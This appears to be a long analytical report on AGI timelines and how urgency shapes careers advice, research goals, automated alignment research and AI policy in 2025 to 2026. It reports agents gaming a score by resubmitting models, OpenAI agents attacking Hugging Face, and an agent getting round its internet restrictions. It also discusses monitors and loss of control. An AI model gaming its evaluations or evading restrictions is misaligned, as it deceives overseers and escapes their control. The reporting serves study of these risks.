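The best-documented shift is in careers advice. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. Its two main reasons were that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that people had limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms took shape. It would keep its existing articles but do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It also suggested that people in every field consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", the time between doing the work and seeing the benefit.

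About 12 of the 38 episodes that 80,000 Hours released on its main podcast in 2024 were about AI. Staff expected about 80% of episodes over the following two years to be about AI. One of them wrote that he had loved covering subjects such as global health and wild animal suffering, and was very sad to cover them less.

The charity also posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers disliked it. One, who worked on AI full time, thought a central organisation shouldn't commit to one cause when it was so uncertain which mattered most. Another argued that if transformative AI were only five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be as effective as possible now, whether or not those experts believed in short timelines. Organisers of a student group in Chicago expected to stop sending new members to the charity for advice. Staff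 replied that they would continue to cover nuclear and biological risks where these were relevant to AI, and that failing to tell people how urgent the problem of AI seemed would also have downsides.

A reader also objected to 80,000 Hours citing a Metaculus forecast of AGI, because a system could meet the question's criteria without completing any task that takes days or weeks. Staff agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said they had included the forecast mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

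The most useful suggestion came from a commenter called untanglerfish, who asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if short timelines proved false, for example if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. In early 2026, the charity changed "AGI by 2030" on its page to AGI "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It did not give either period a probability above 50%, and it kept its strategy.

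It was entitled to do so, since AGI within ten years could still be the most important problem in the world. But the longer timeline weakens the case for shortening every project, and with a published rule, readers would have known which evidence could change the strategy. Tying the rule to investment or test results, as untanglerfish proposed, looks wiser than tying it to forecasts. Several prominent forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier again within about a year, so an organisation that followed them would have had to reorganise twice.

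This episode shows that a belief about timelines can redirect a whole organisation. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because most of what the charity gave up was work on other causes. We also don't know how many people have chosen a different career as a result.

### AGI as the goal of the field

A broader complaint is that pursuing AGI crowds out other goals for AI research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six traps that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

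| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | "AGI" itself |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague aims lead to claims that nobody can test | Calling a model's ability to connect objects with their surroundings "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones | Defining intelligence without saying which abilities are worth having, and why |
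| Goal lottery | Luck or money selects the goal | Chasing top scores on popular tests for the sake of reputation |
| Generality debt | Researchers put off deciding what a system is for | Praising a model's "generality" without defining it |
| Normalised exclusion | A few people choose goals that affect everyone | Companies with the most computing power setting the agenda |

OpenAI illustrates the first trap. It publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either standard without meeting the other.

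Forecasts of AGI can differ in the same way (see section 1). 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible, mainly using a definition that requires AI to match the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues gave the same date but meant AI that matches the top 1%.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state much more specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. For example, funders could spread computing power among different approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that some definitions of AGI help, including DeepMind's scale, the source of both standards above. But they would still drop AGI as the field's goal rather than settle for a better definition. They think the usual reason for wanting AGI as a goal, that it unifies the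 field, conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word has acquired too much hype for any definition to rescue it. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest benefiting people.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a persuasive case against vague goals, but it is only loosely connected to urgency. A laboratory that expected AGI in 2070 could fall into all six traps. A deadline probably makes some of them worse, since people racing towards one target have little time to ask whether it is the right one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't measure this effect, or how much research would have gone elsewhere if nobody had talked about AGI. Several of their examples, such as the chase for high scores, would exist without such talk.

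The advice to replace AGI with more specific research goals also suits some researchers better than others. People who work on AI safety because they fear AGI are reacting to companies that pursue it, not pursuing it themselves, and those companies would continue even if every academic stopped using the word. Safety researchers still benefit from setting specific goals, because a team can succeed or fail at "detect when an agent hides its actions from a monitor" but not at "prepare for AGI by 2028".

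### Leaving the long-term research to AI

Section 6 discussed the argument for making AI safe first and leaving other problems to it. If AI will soon be able to do ten years of theory in a few weeks, the same argument could excuse neglecting long-term safety research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, tests part of this idea. In the study, AI agents worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

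Each fault had between three and five tests. If a method closes a share *c* of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one on each of *n* tests, its overall score is

(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests but only 5% on a third therefore scores 20%, although its ordinary average is 28%. If a method makes no progress on one of the tests, it scores zero. This scoring stops an agent from succeeding by exploiting one easy test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

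The agents made progress on all ten faults. In every case, their top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At $150 an hour, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, not counting the chips for training.

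The contest was unequal because the people couldn't test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have benefited from luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at the leading companies might have done better, with more time and stronger incentives.

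Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Earlier published research may have helped them more. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents with a literature survey scored 29.4%, compared with 20.7% for agents without one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, long-term research that people write up now could remain useful after AI has taken over most of the work.

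The agents' methods were also much alike. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same general technique. The worry that urgency makes human researchers converge on the same methods applies to these agents too. Chen and colleagues got more original methods by having another model reject unoriginal proposals, but those methods did better in later audits for one fault and worse for another.

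More importantly, all ten faults already had tests, and an agent learned within about an hour whether its idea had worked. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment take far longer, and that new or rare faults may have no test. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

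Long-term safety research mostly lacks such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute argue that handing this research to AI agents could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is reliably flawed, such as deciding whether good behaviour in experiments means that a far more capable model will be safe. If people reward agents for work that looks right, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing.

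Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five miss it, the true figure is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in research done by AI, because agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments showed they were wrong. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if they discover it only by releasing a dangerous AI.

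The two papers together suggest that as AI takes over more of the quick experiments, people will have more reason to work on slow questions, even though short timelines seem to favour quick work. AI agents are already good at quick, clearly scored experiments on current models. They have yet to show that they can do the slower work of deciding what to measure and what the results mean, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at it. Agents may learn to do this by 2029 as well, but somebody will still have to judge whether their theories are right, and the people best able to do so will be those who started studying the subject years earlier.

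## Does urgency distort policy?

Governments have to set AI policy before anyone knows which timeline is right, and critics say that talk of time running out leads to bad decisions. They argue that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, makes one future look inevitable, benefits the companies that engage in it, produces hasty laws and exhausts the people who would have to act. These are separate claims that need separate evidence, and some have very little.

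### Harms that are already here

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, notes that it called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". Müller and Spielkamp make the complaint more carefully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously, but object that AGI gets outsized attention and money while existing models already need governing. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research, and a fellow it placed in 2022 with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. They don't say how much funders spend on present harms, or whether that amount fell.

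Müller and Spielkamp blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. On that view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all future generations, outweighs any injustice to people alive today. Their objection has less force against claims about the next eighteen months. If AI could escape control in 2028, the people it would harm are alive now, so one can take the danger seriously without counting future generations. They also object that the probabilities are personal judgements rather than observed frequencies, which applies equally to short and long timelines.

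The writer Eryk Salvaggio, a co-author of the paper on AGI as a research goal discussed in section 7, brings the complaint to policymakers in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). He cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were judging one method, not predicting dates, and the survey is now almost two years old. Salvaggio also warns that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to postpone hard decisions, such as how to limit AI's energy use, in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis.

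Salvaggio's later essay, *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), describes how this works in meetings. He says people who think AGI is inevitable have shaped the vocabulary of AI policy, so asking how to stop AGI from controlling society sounds neutral, while asking the same about AI companies sounds political. He has seen sceptics apologise before raising doubts. His evidence is his own experience of such meetings, which is useful but can't show how common the problem is.

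Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

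Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first study. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

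This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop the public from caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, because Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public and measured what they thought rather than what they did. They also didn't vary how soon the catastrophe would come. Legislators have limited time, so a committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on insurance algorithms, whereas a voter can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another.

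Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of lawmakers, and the record in Congress is ambiguous. Most of the bills in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) deal with advanced models or rogue agents, but WLRN was looking for bills of that kind. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that covers fraud, whistleblowers and the labour market as well as the largest developers. Alarm about future AI may even have put some of those measures on the agenda.

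### One future, few options

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that each side in the debate describes AI's course as fixed, and so narrows what governments think they can do. They compared manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological growth; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised groups. They examined how each text describes the desired future, who wins and loses, AI's place in the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

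Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that people who fear extinction push for centralised control, people who want acceleration reject regulation, and some critics of present-day AI come to see reform as futile. Their analysis shows what the three manifestos leave out, but not whether the manifestos led any government to neglect those issues. Three texts are also a small sample, and they call their result a snapshot.

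The charge that these texts treat AI as inevitable also fits some of them badly. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it. Governments also described AI as unavoidable before the current deadlines. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study that found such language in the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany.

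Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a financial explanation. Ordinary hype creates an "illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity", which presses investors to commit money before they can check the promises. What he calls "deep hype" places the promised transformation in a vague and distant future, so nobody can check it and the investment continues for longer. He thinks venture capitalists sustain deep hype because they profit from bets on machines that don't exist yet. He also thinks deep hype helps companies present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the proper guardians of the future.

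His paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements by AI leaders, so it can suggest how hype works but not how much hype has changed policy. It also distinguishes open-ended promises from short-term predictions, which critics often conflate. A promise of AGI "some day" is deep hype by his definition, whereas people can check a claim about the next eighteen months in June 2028. A short-term prediction is least open to his criticism when the speaker states in advance what would count as being wrong.

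### Who gains from alarm

Müller and Spielkamp point out that existential risk is a convenient worry for a company. If AI remains controllable, the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Rules against discrimination or emotional manipulation, however, would cost money next year. In September 2026, President Trump drew the opposite conclusion about the companies' interests. According to WLRN, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

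When a company has an interest in a claim, the claim may still be true, but outsiders have reason to examine what the company proposes, especially which parts it has worked out in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American research group, examined the framework for regulation that OpenAI published in June in this way. The most fully specified part was preemption, under which federal law would override state laws. OpenAI gave far less detail on how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing, and the rest of the framework wouldn't work without those. If Congress adopted only the finished parts, OpenAI would be free of state rules before the federal system meant to replace them existed.

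Rules can also help the largest companies by burdening smaller rivals. The June draft's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold meant to avoid this problem. An agreed limit on the pace of progress would be harder to make neutral, because the leading company would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally.

### Deadlines for racing

Opponents of slowing AI development also cite short deadlines. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for lighter regulation of American technology companies, uses "the next 24 months" as a reason to race China. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Facebook, now Meta, had provided the group's first $4 million. Meta develops AI and would gain from the policy the group advocates, so the claim deserves the same scrutiny as one from Anthropic or OpenAI, though the funding doesn't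 refute it.

Some people want Congress to legislate quickly to prevent state laws. Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that time is running out for Congress to act before the states create a "tangled thicket" of conflicting rules. It also tells Congress to resist "fear-driven regulation". It recommends a moderate approach in which Congress writes lasting principles and leaves the technical tests to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that can revise them faster.

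The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which many AI researchers signed in the summer of 2026, is based on much the same belief in rapid progress but reaches a different conclusion. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the letter asks companies and governments to develop the ability to slow AI down later, if AI begins to improve itself too fast for people to keep up, but doesn't ask anyone to stop now. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Another supporter, Daniel Eth, compares the idea to not attaching a rocket engine to a car unless you can turn the engine off.

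Samuel Hammond, an economist who defends the idea, expects that once research is fully automated, gains that used to take three to six months will arrive at least daily. He wants companies to set up a joint body, with a narrow exemption from competition law, that could insert delays between models. He also mentioned that a simple extrapolation of release dates implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted the schedule made sense. Anthropic now plans to begin training its next model that month, so the extrapolation has not held up.

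The belief that the next two years are decisive doesn't favour any one policy. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be the irreversible disaster will want to speed up AI development, while someone who thinks the disaster would be losing control of AI will want to slow it down. Urgency raises the stakes of their disagreement, but it isn't evidence for either view.

### Haste and fatigue

The case against hasty rules is plausible. According to an article in Lawfare, many American proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, and their definitions may not cover the models of a few years from now. Under the revenue threshold in the June draft, for example, a company with $400 million in revenue and a very dangerous model would escape the main duties. The drafters allowed for some mistakes by making the override of state laws expire after three years.

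So far, Congress has not acted hastily on AI. After the alarm of September 2026, the House of Representatives had one working week left before it adjourned for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. If urgency does produce bad American laws, it will probably be after a disaster, when members of Congress all want to vote for some response.

Campaigners who want quick action should perhaps worry more about being ignored. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert describes a colleague who wanted to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years unless they agreed to certain measures. Seifert replies that diplomats constantly hear such warnings from thousands of scientists, who bring detailed forecasts of catastrophe in dozens of fields, usually with a deadline two to four years away. Officials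 rely on a few close advisers, whose teams would fall apart if they changed course for every impressive outsider.

Such discounting can be rational. Suppose a minister has heard fifty appeals to act within two years, and two of them turned out to be right. She should start by giving the fifty-first a 4% chance of being right. To raise that to an even chance, she would need evidence that is 24 times more likely if the appeal is right than if it is wrong. Eminent signatories won't provide that evidence if the 48 mistaken appeals had them too. Seifert advises campaigners to find out what an official needs for the next step, perhaps something that can win approval next week, and to help with that. His advice is based on experience, not data, and it works slowly, which is a serious drawback if the deadline is real.

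There is little evidence that missed deadlines have made this worse, though one would expect them to. Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline passed in April 2026, and in November a spokesperson for the leader of the Senate Democrats said they would make AI a top priority. Voters may have paid more attention to events and their own worries than to deadlines. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

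### The price of waiting

Urgency could also distort policy by making delay look harmless. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay is harmful because about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

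In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97% is worth taking. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

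The choice in that model is between now and never. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for no more than a few years. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon lowers the risk and very slow research means that waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he favours moving fast until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

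Bostrom's argument leaves more room for a slowdown than it seems to. With 40 years of life left on average and a constant death rate, about 2.5% of people die each year. The benefit of a year's delay then roughly offsets those deaths if the delay raises the chance of a good outcome by the same proportion, for example from 80% to 82%. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, which is under 1% of the population a year, an even smaller improvement would be enough. If Amodei is right to hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a delay of that length would easily be justified by this measure. Including future generations would strengthen the case for caution, as Bostrom showed in 2003. Even a short delay would not be justified if companies did nothing about safety during it.

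### Acting before there is proof

Defenders of early rules say that waiting for proof can mean acting too late. In his June essay, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, since they have grave powers. But he argues that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses.

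Suppose a law takes two years to write, pass and bring into force. Under the constant-hazard formula, if the median time to critical AI is five years, a government that starts now has a 24% chance of being too late. If it first waits eighteen months for better evidence, the chance is 38%. With a twelve-year median, the figures are 11% and 18%. Waiting therefore raises the risk of being too late by 14 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second, which is worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to improve the law a good deal.

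The case for some measures depends little on the evidence for AGI. Amodei says that safety advocates, including his company, mostly asked for transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on AI's effects on jobs, because these keep options open or help governments see what is coming. Even Salvaggio, who thinks the evidence for AGI is flimsy, writes that rules set in advance can prevent needless catastrophes.

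A law can also set how much proof a government needs before it acts. The Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The requirement that the risk be imminent would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also stop the secretary from acting on a serious danger that was still a year away, when there was time to deal with it calmly.

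### What the alarm of 2026 produced

The first results came from companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI again paused work, stopping all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

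These pauses were real but short, and particular failures prompted them more than any general deadline did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after announcing the second pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month. Both companies said they meant to slow their work, not stop it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

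The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. The accord was probably both quick and weak because it was a voluntary promise, which doesn't need a vote in Congress.

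Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for binding rules on 30 November. He still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants in law instead:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
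- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would keep recursive self-improvement from running without human involvement.
- A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

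For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future ones. Anthropic has begun with 14 days and has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest case in 2026 of a company slowing down in response to an argument rather than an incident.

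In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the offer is nowhere near enough. He assumes that humans lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress stops during each wait. Waiting fourteen days for each generation would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. The table extends this calculation to Amodei's longer periods. The last column shows how many generations could fit in a year if building them took no time.

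| Waiting period | Delay over six generations | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | about 1 year | 6 |
| 90 days | about 18 months | 4 |

Häggström's assumptions favour Anthropic, because research would continue during the wait with the previous model, making the true delay shorter. At today's pace the 14 days hardly matter, because they add only about 8% to a six-month round of improvement. They would matter more if rounds shrank to a few weeks, which is the situation the rule is for. A two-week wait would rule out the unlimited growth in a finite time described in section 4, but it would still allow 26 generations in a year, enough to overwhelm anyone trying to test them.

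Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. In his view, someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei answers that a leading company has more power to pull the others towards safer practices. This might justify refusing to wait 90 days alone, since rivals are close behind, but it's a weaker excuse for waiting only 14. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before its next training run suggests that it can wait longer than 14 days.

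Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who liked the essay but said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before with official approval. They argue that regulators can't reliably tell which models are dangerous, so approving models one by one won't work.

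Critics who want less regulation were also unhappy with Amodei's proposals. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative *National Review*, that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had already complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks predicted that models would face long waits for approval while China ignored such rules.

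Anthropic listed its shares in November, and the blogger Alberto Romero noted that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the sale. Romero thinks Amodei is mostly honest, since he called for regulation long before he had the power to impose any. The company's mixed record could support either view. It backed California's SB 53, which restricts it a little, and the October bill, which would have restricted the government. The November proposals would let officials stop the company's most valuable work, and a company that wanted only to look safe would be unlikely to support them unless it expected them to fail.

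They may well fail. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and remains president until January 2029, so any federal law passed before June 2028 needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. To find out sooner whether Anthropic is sincere, Bullock has proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that the company say publicly whether it supports it.

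## How should effort be divided between near and distant scenarios?

People can decide how to prepare for critical AI without knowing when it will arrive. They need to list the plausible scenarios, estimate how likely each one is, and estimate the leverage of a piece of work in each, meaning how much it would improve the outcome if that scenario came true. The expected value of the work is then

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ,

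where *p* is the probability of a scenario and *L* is the leverage of the work in it.

Suppose a researcher must choose between writing safety tests for next year's models and setting up a training programme for new researchers. The tests are worth 10 units if critical AI arrives by June 2028 and 3 if it arrives later. The programme is worth 1 unit if AI arrives by then and 8 if it arrives later. If she gives early arrival a 20% chance, the tests are worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.4, and the programme is worth 6.6. At 50%, the tests are worth 6.5 and the programme 4.5. The two are equal at about 36%, so her choice is the same whether the chance is 15% or 30%.

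A whole field shouldn't put all its effort into the highest-scoring work, because the best opportunities run out. If each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit, the ideal shares of effort are proportional to *p* × *L*, probability times leverage. If an early scenario has a 20% chance, a later one has an 80% chance, and effort has twice as much leverage in the early one, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8. The early scenario should then get a third of the effort, well above its 20% probability.

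### Broad timelines

Toby Ord recommends this kind of hedging in a 2026 essay on what he calls broad timelines. He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, defining it as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that level because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval is from 3 to 100 years away.

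He thinks everyone's forecast should be about this wide. Well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast means assuming most of them are wrong. The forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by US presidential terms. The last column below adds the chance of arrival in each term if such AI has not arrived before it.

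| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability | Chance if nothing has arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| After that, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | |

The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would be wrong nearly two times in three. Adjusting for the part of the current term that has already passed, the hazard stays between roughly 10% and 15% a year until 2037, so no short period stands out even in this forecast. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier, as section 2 described, so the current term would presumably get a larger share now.

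Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing such uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because the experts also think it may not erupt. By the rule above, she should be willing to spend up to a fifth as much on an evacuation plan as the losses it would prevent in an eruption. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen too late for anything but crude measures.

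The scenarios also differ in the state of the world when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technology will probably be the ones we have now. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. American limits on chip sales will have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. A financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies. Unemployment may be above 10%, with voters demanding rules that no legislature would pass today. People who warned of danger in the 2020s may have lost their influence because so many years passed without the harm they predicted.

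Ord doesn't claim that all of this will happen, but plans built around present conditions become less likely to fit the longer the wait. A campaigner who has spent two years winning one official's trust has a lot of influence while that official is in office and perhaps none afterwards. Ord therefore advises people to be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever now runs the companies and governments, and to spend less time following daily AI news.

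### When a slow project is worth starting

Ord used to think he had no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The book therefore has about 80% of the value it would have if he were certain of having those five years.

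The same reasoning gives a general test. Let *q* be the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, and suppose the project is then worthless. A quick project that pays off almost at once is worth *V*. The slow project is better if its value when it succeeds is more than

*V* / (1 − *q*).

A slow project with a 20% chance of being too late has to be worth 1.25 times as much as a quick one to have the same expected value. With a 50% chance it has to be worth twice as much, and with an 80% chance five times. Section 7 applied the same test to research under a constant hazard, but the test works for any forecast.

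Few people work on AI safety now compared with how many probably will later, so an hour of direct work may also do more good today than in 2031. Ord accepts that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If working early doubles a quick project's value, a slow project with a 20% chance of being late must be worth 2.5 times the quick project's original value, if finished on time, to match it.

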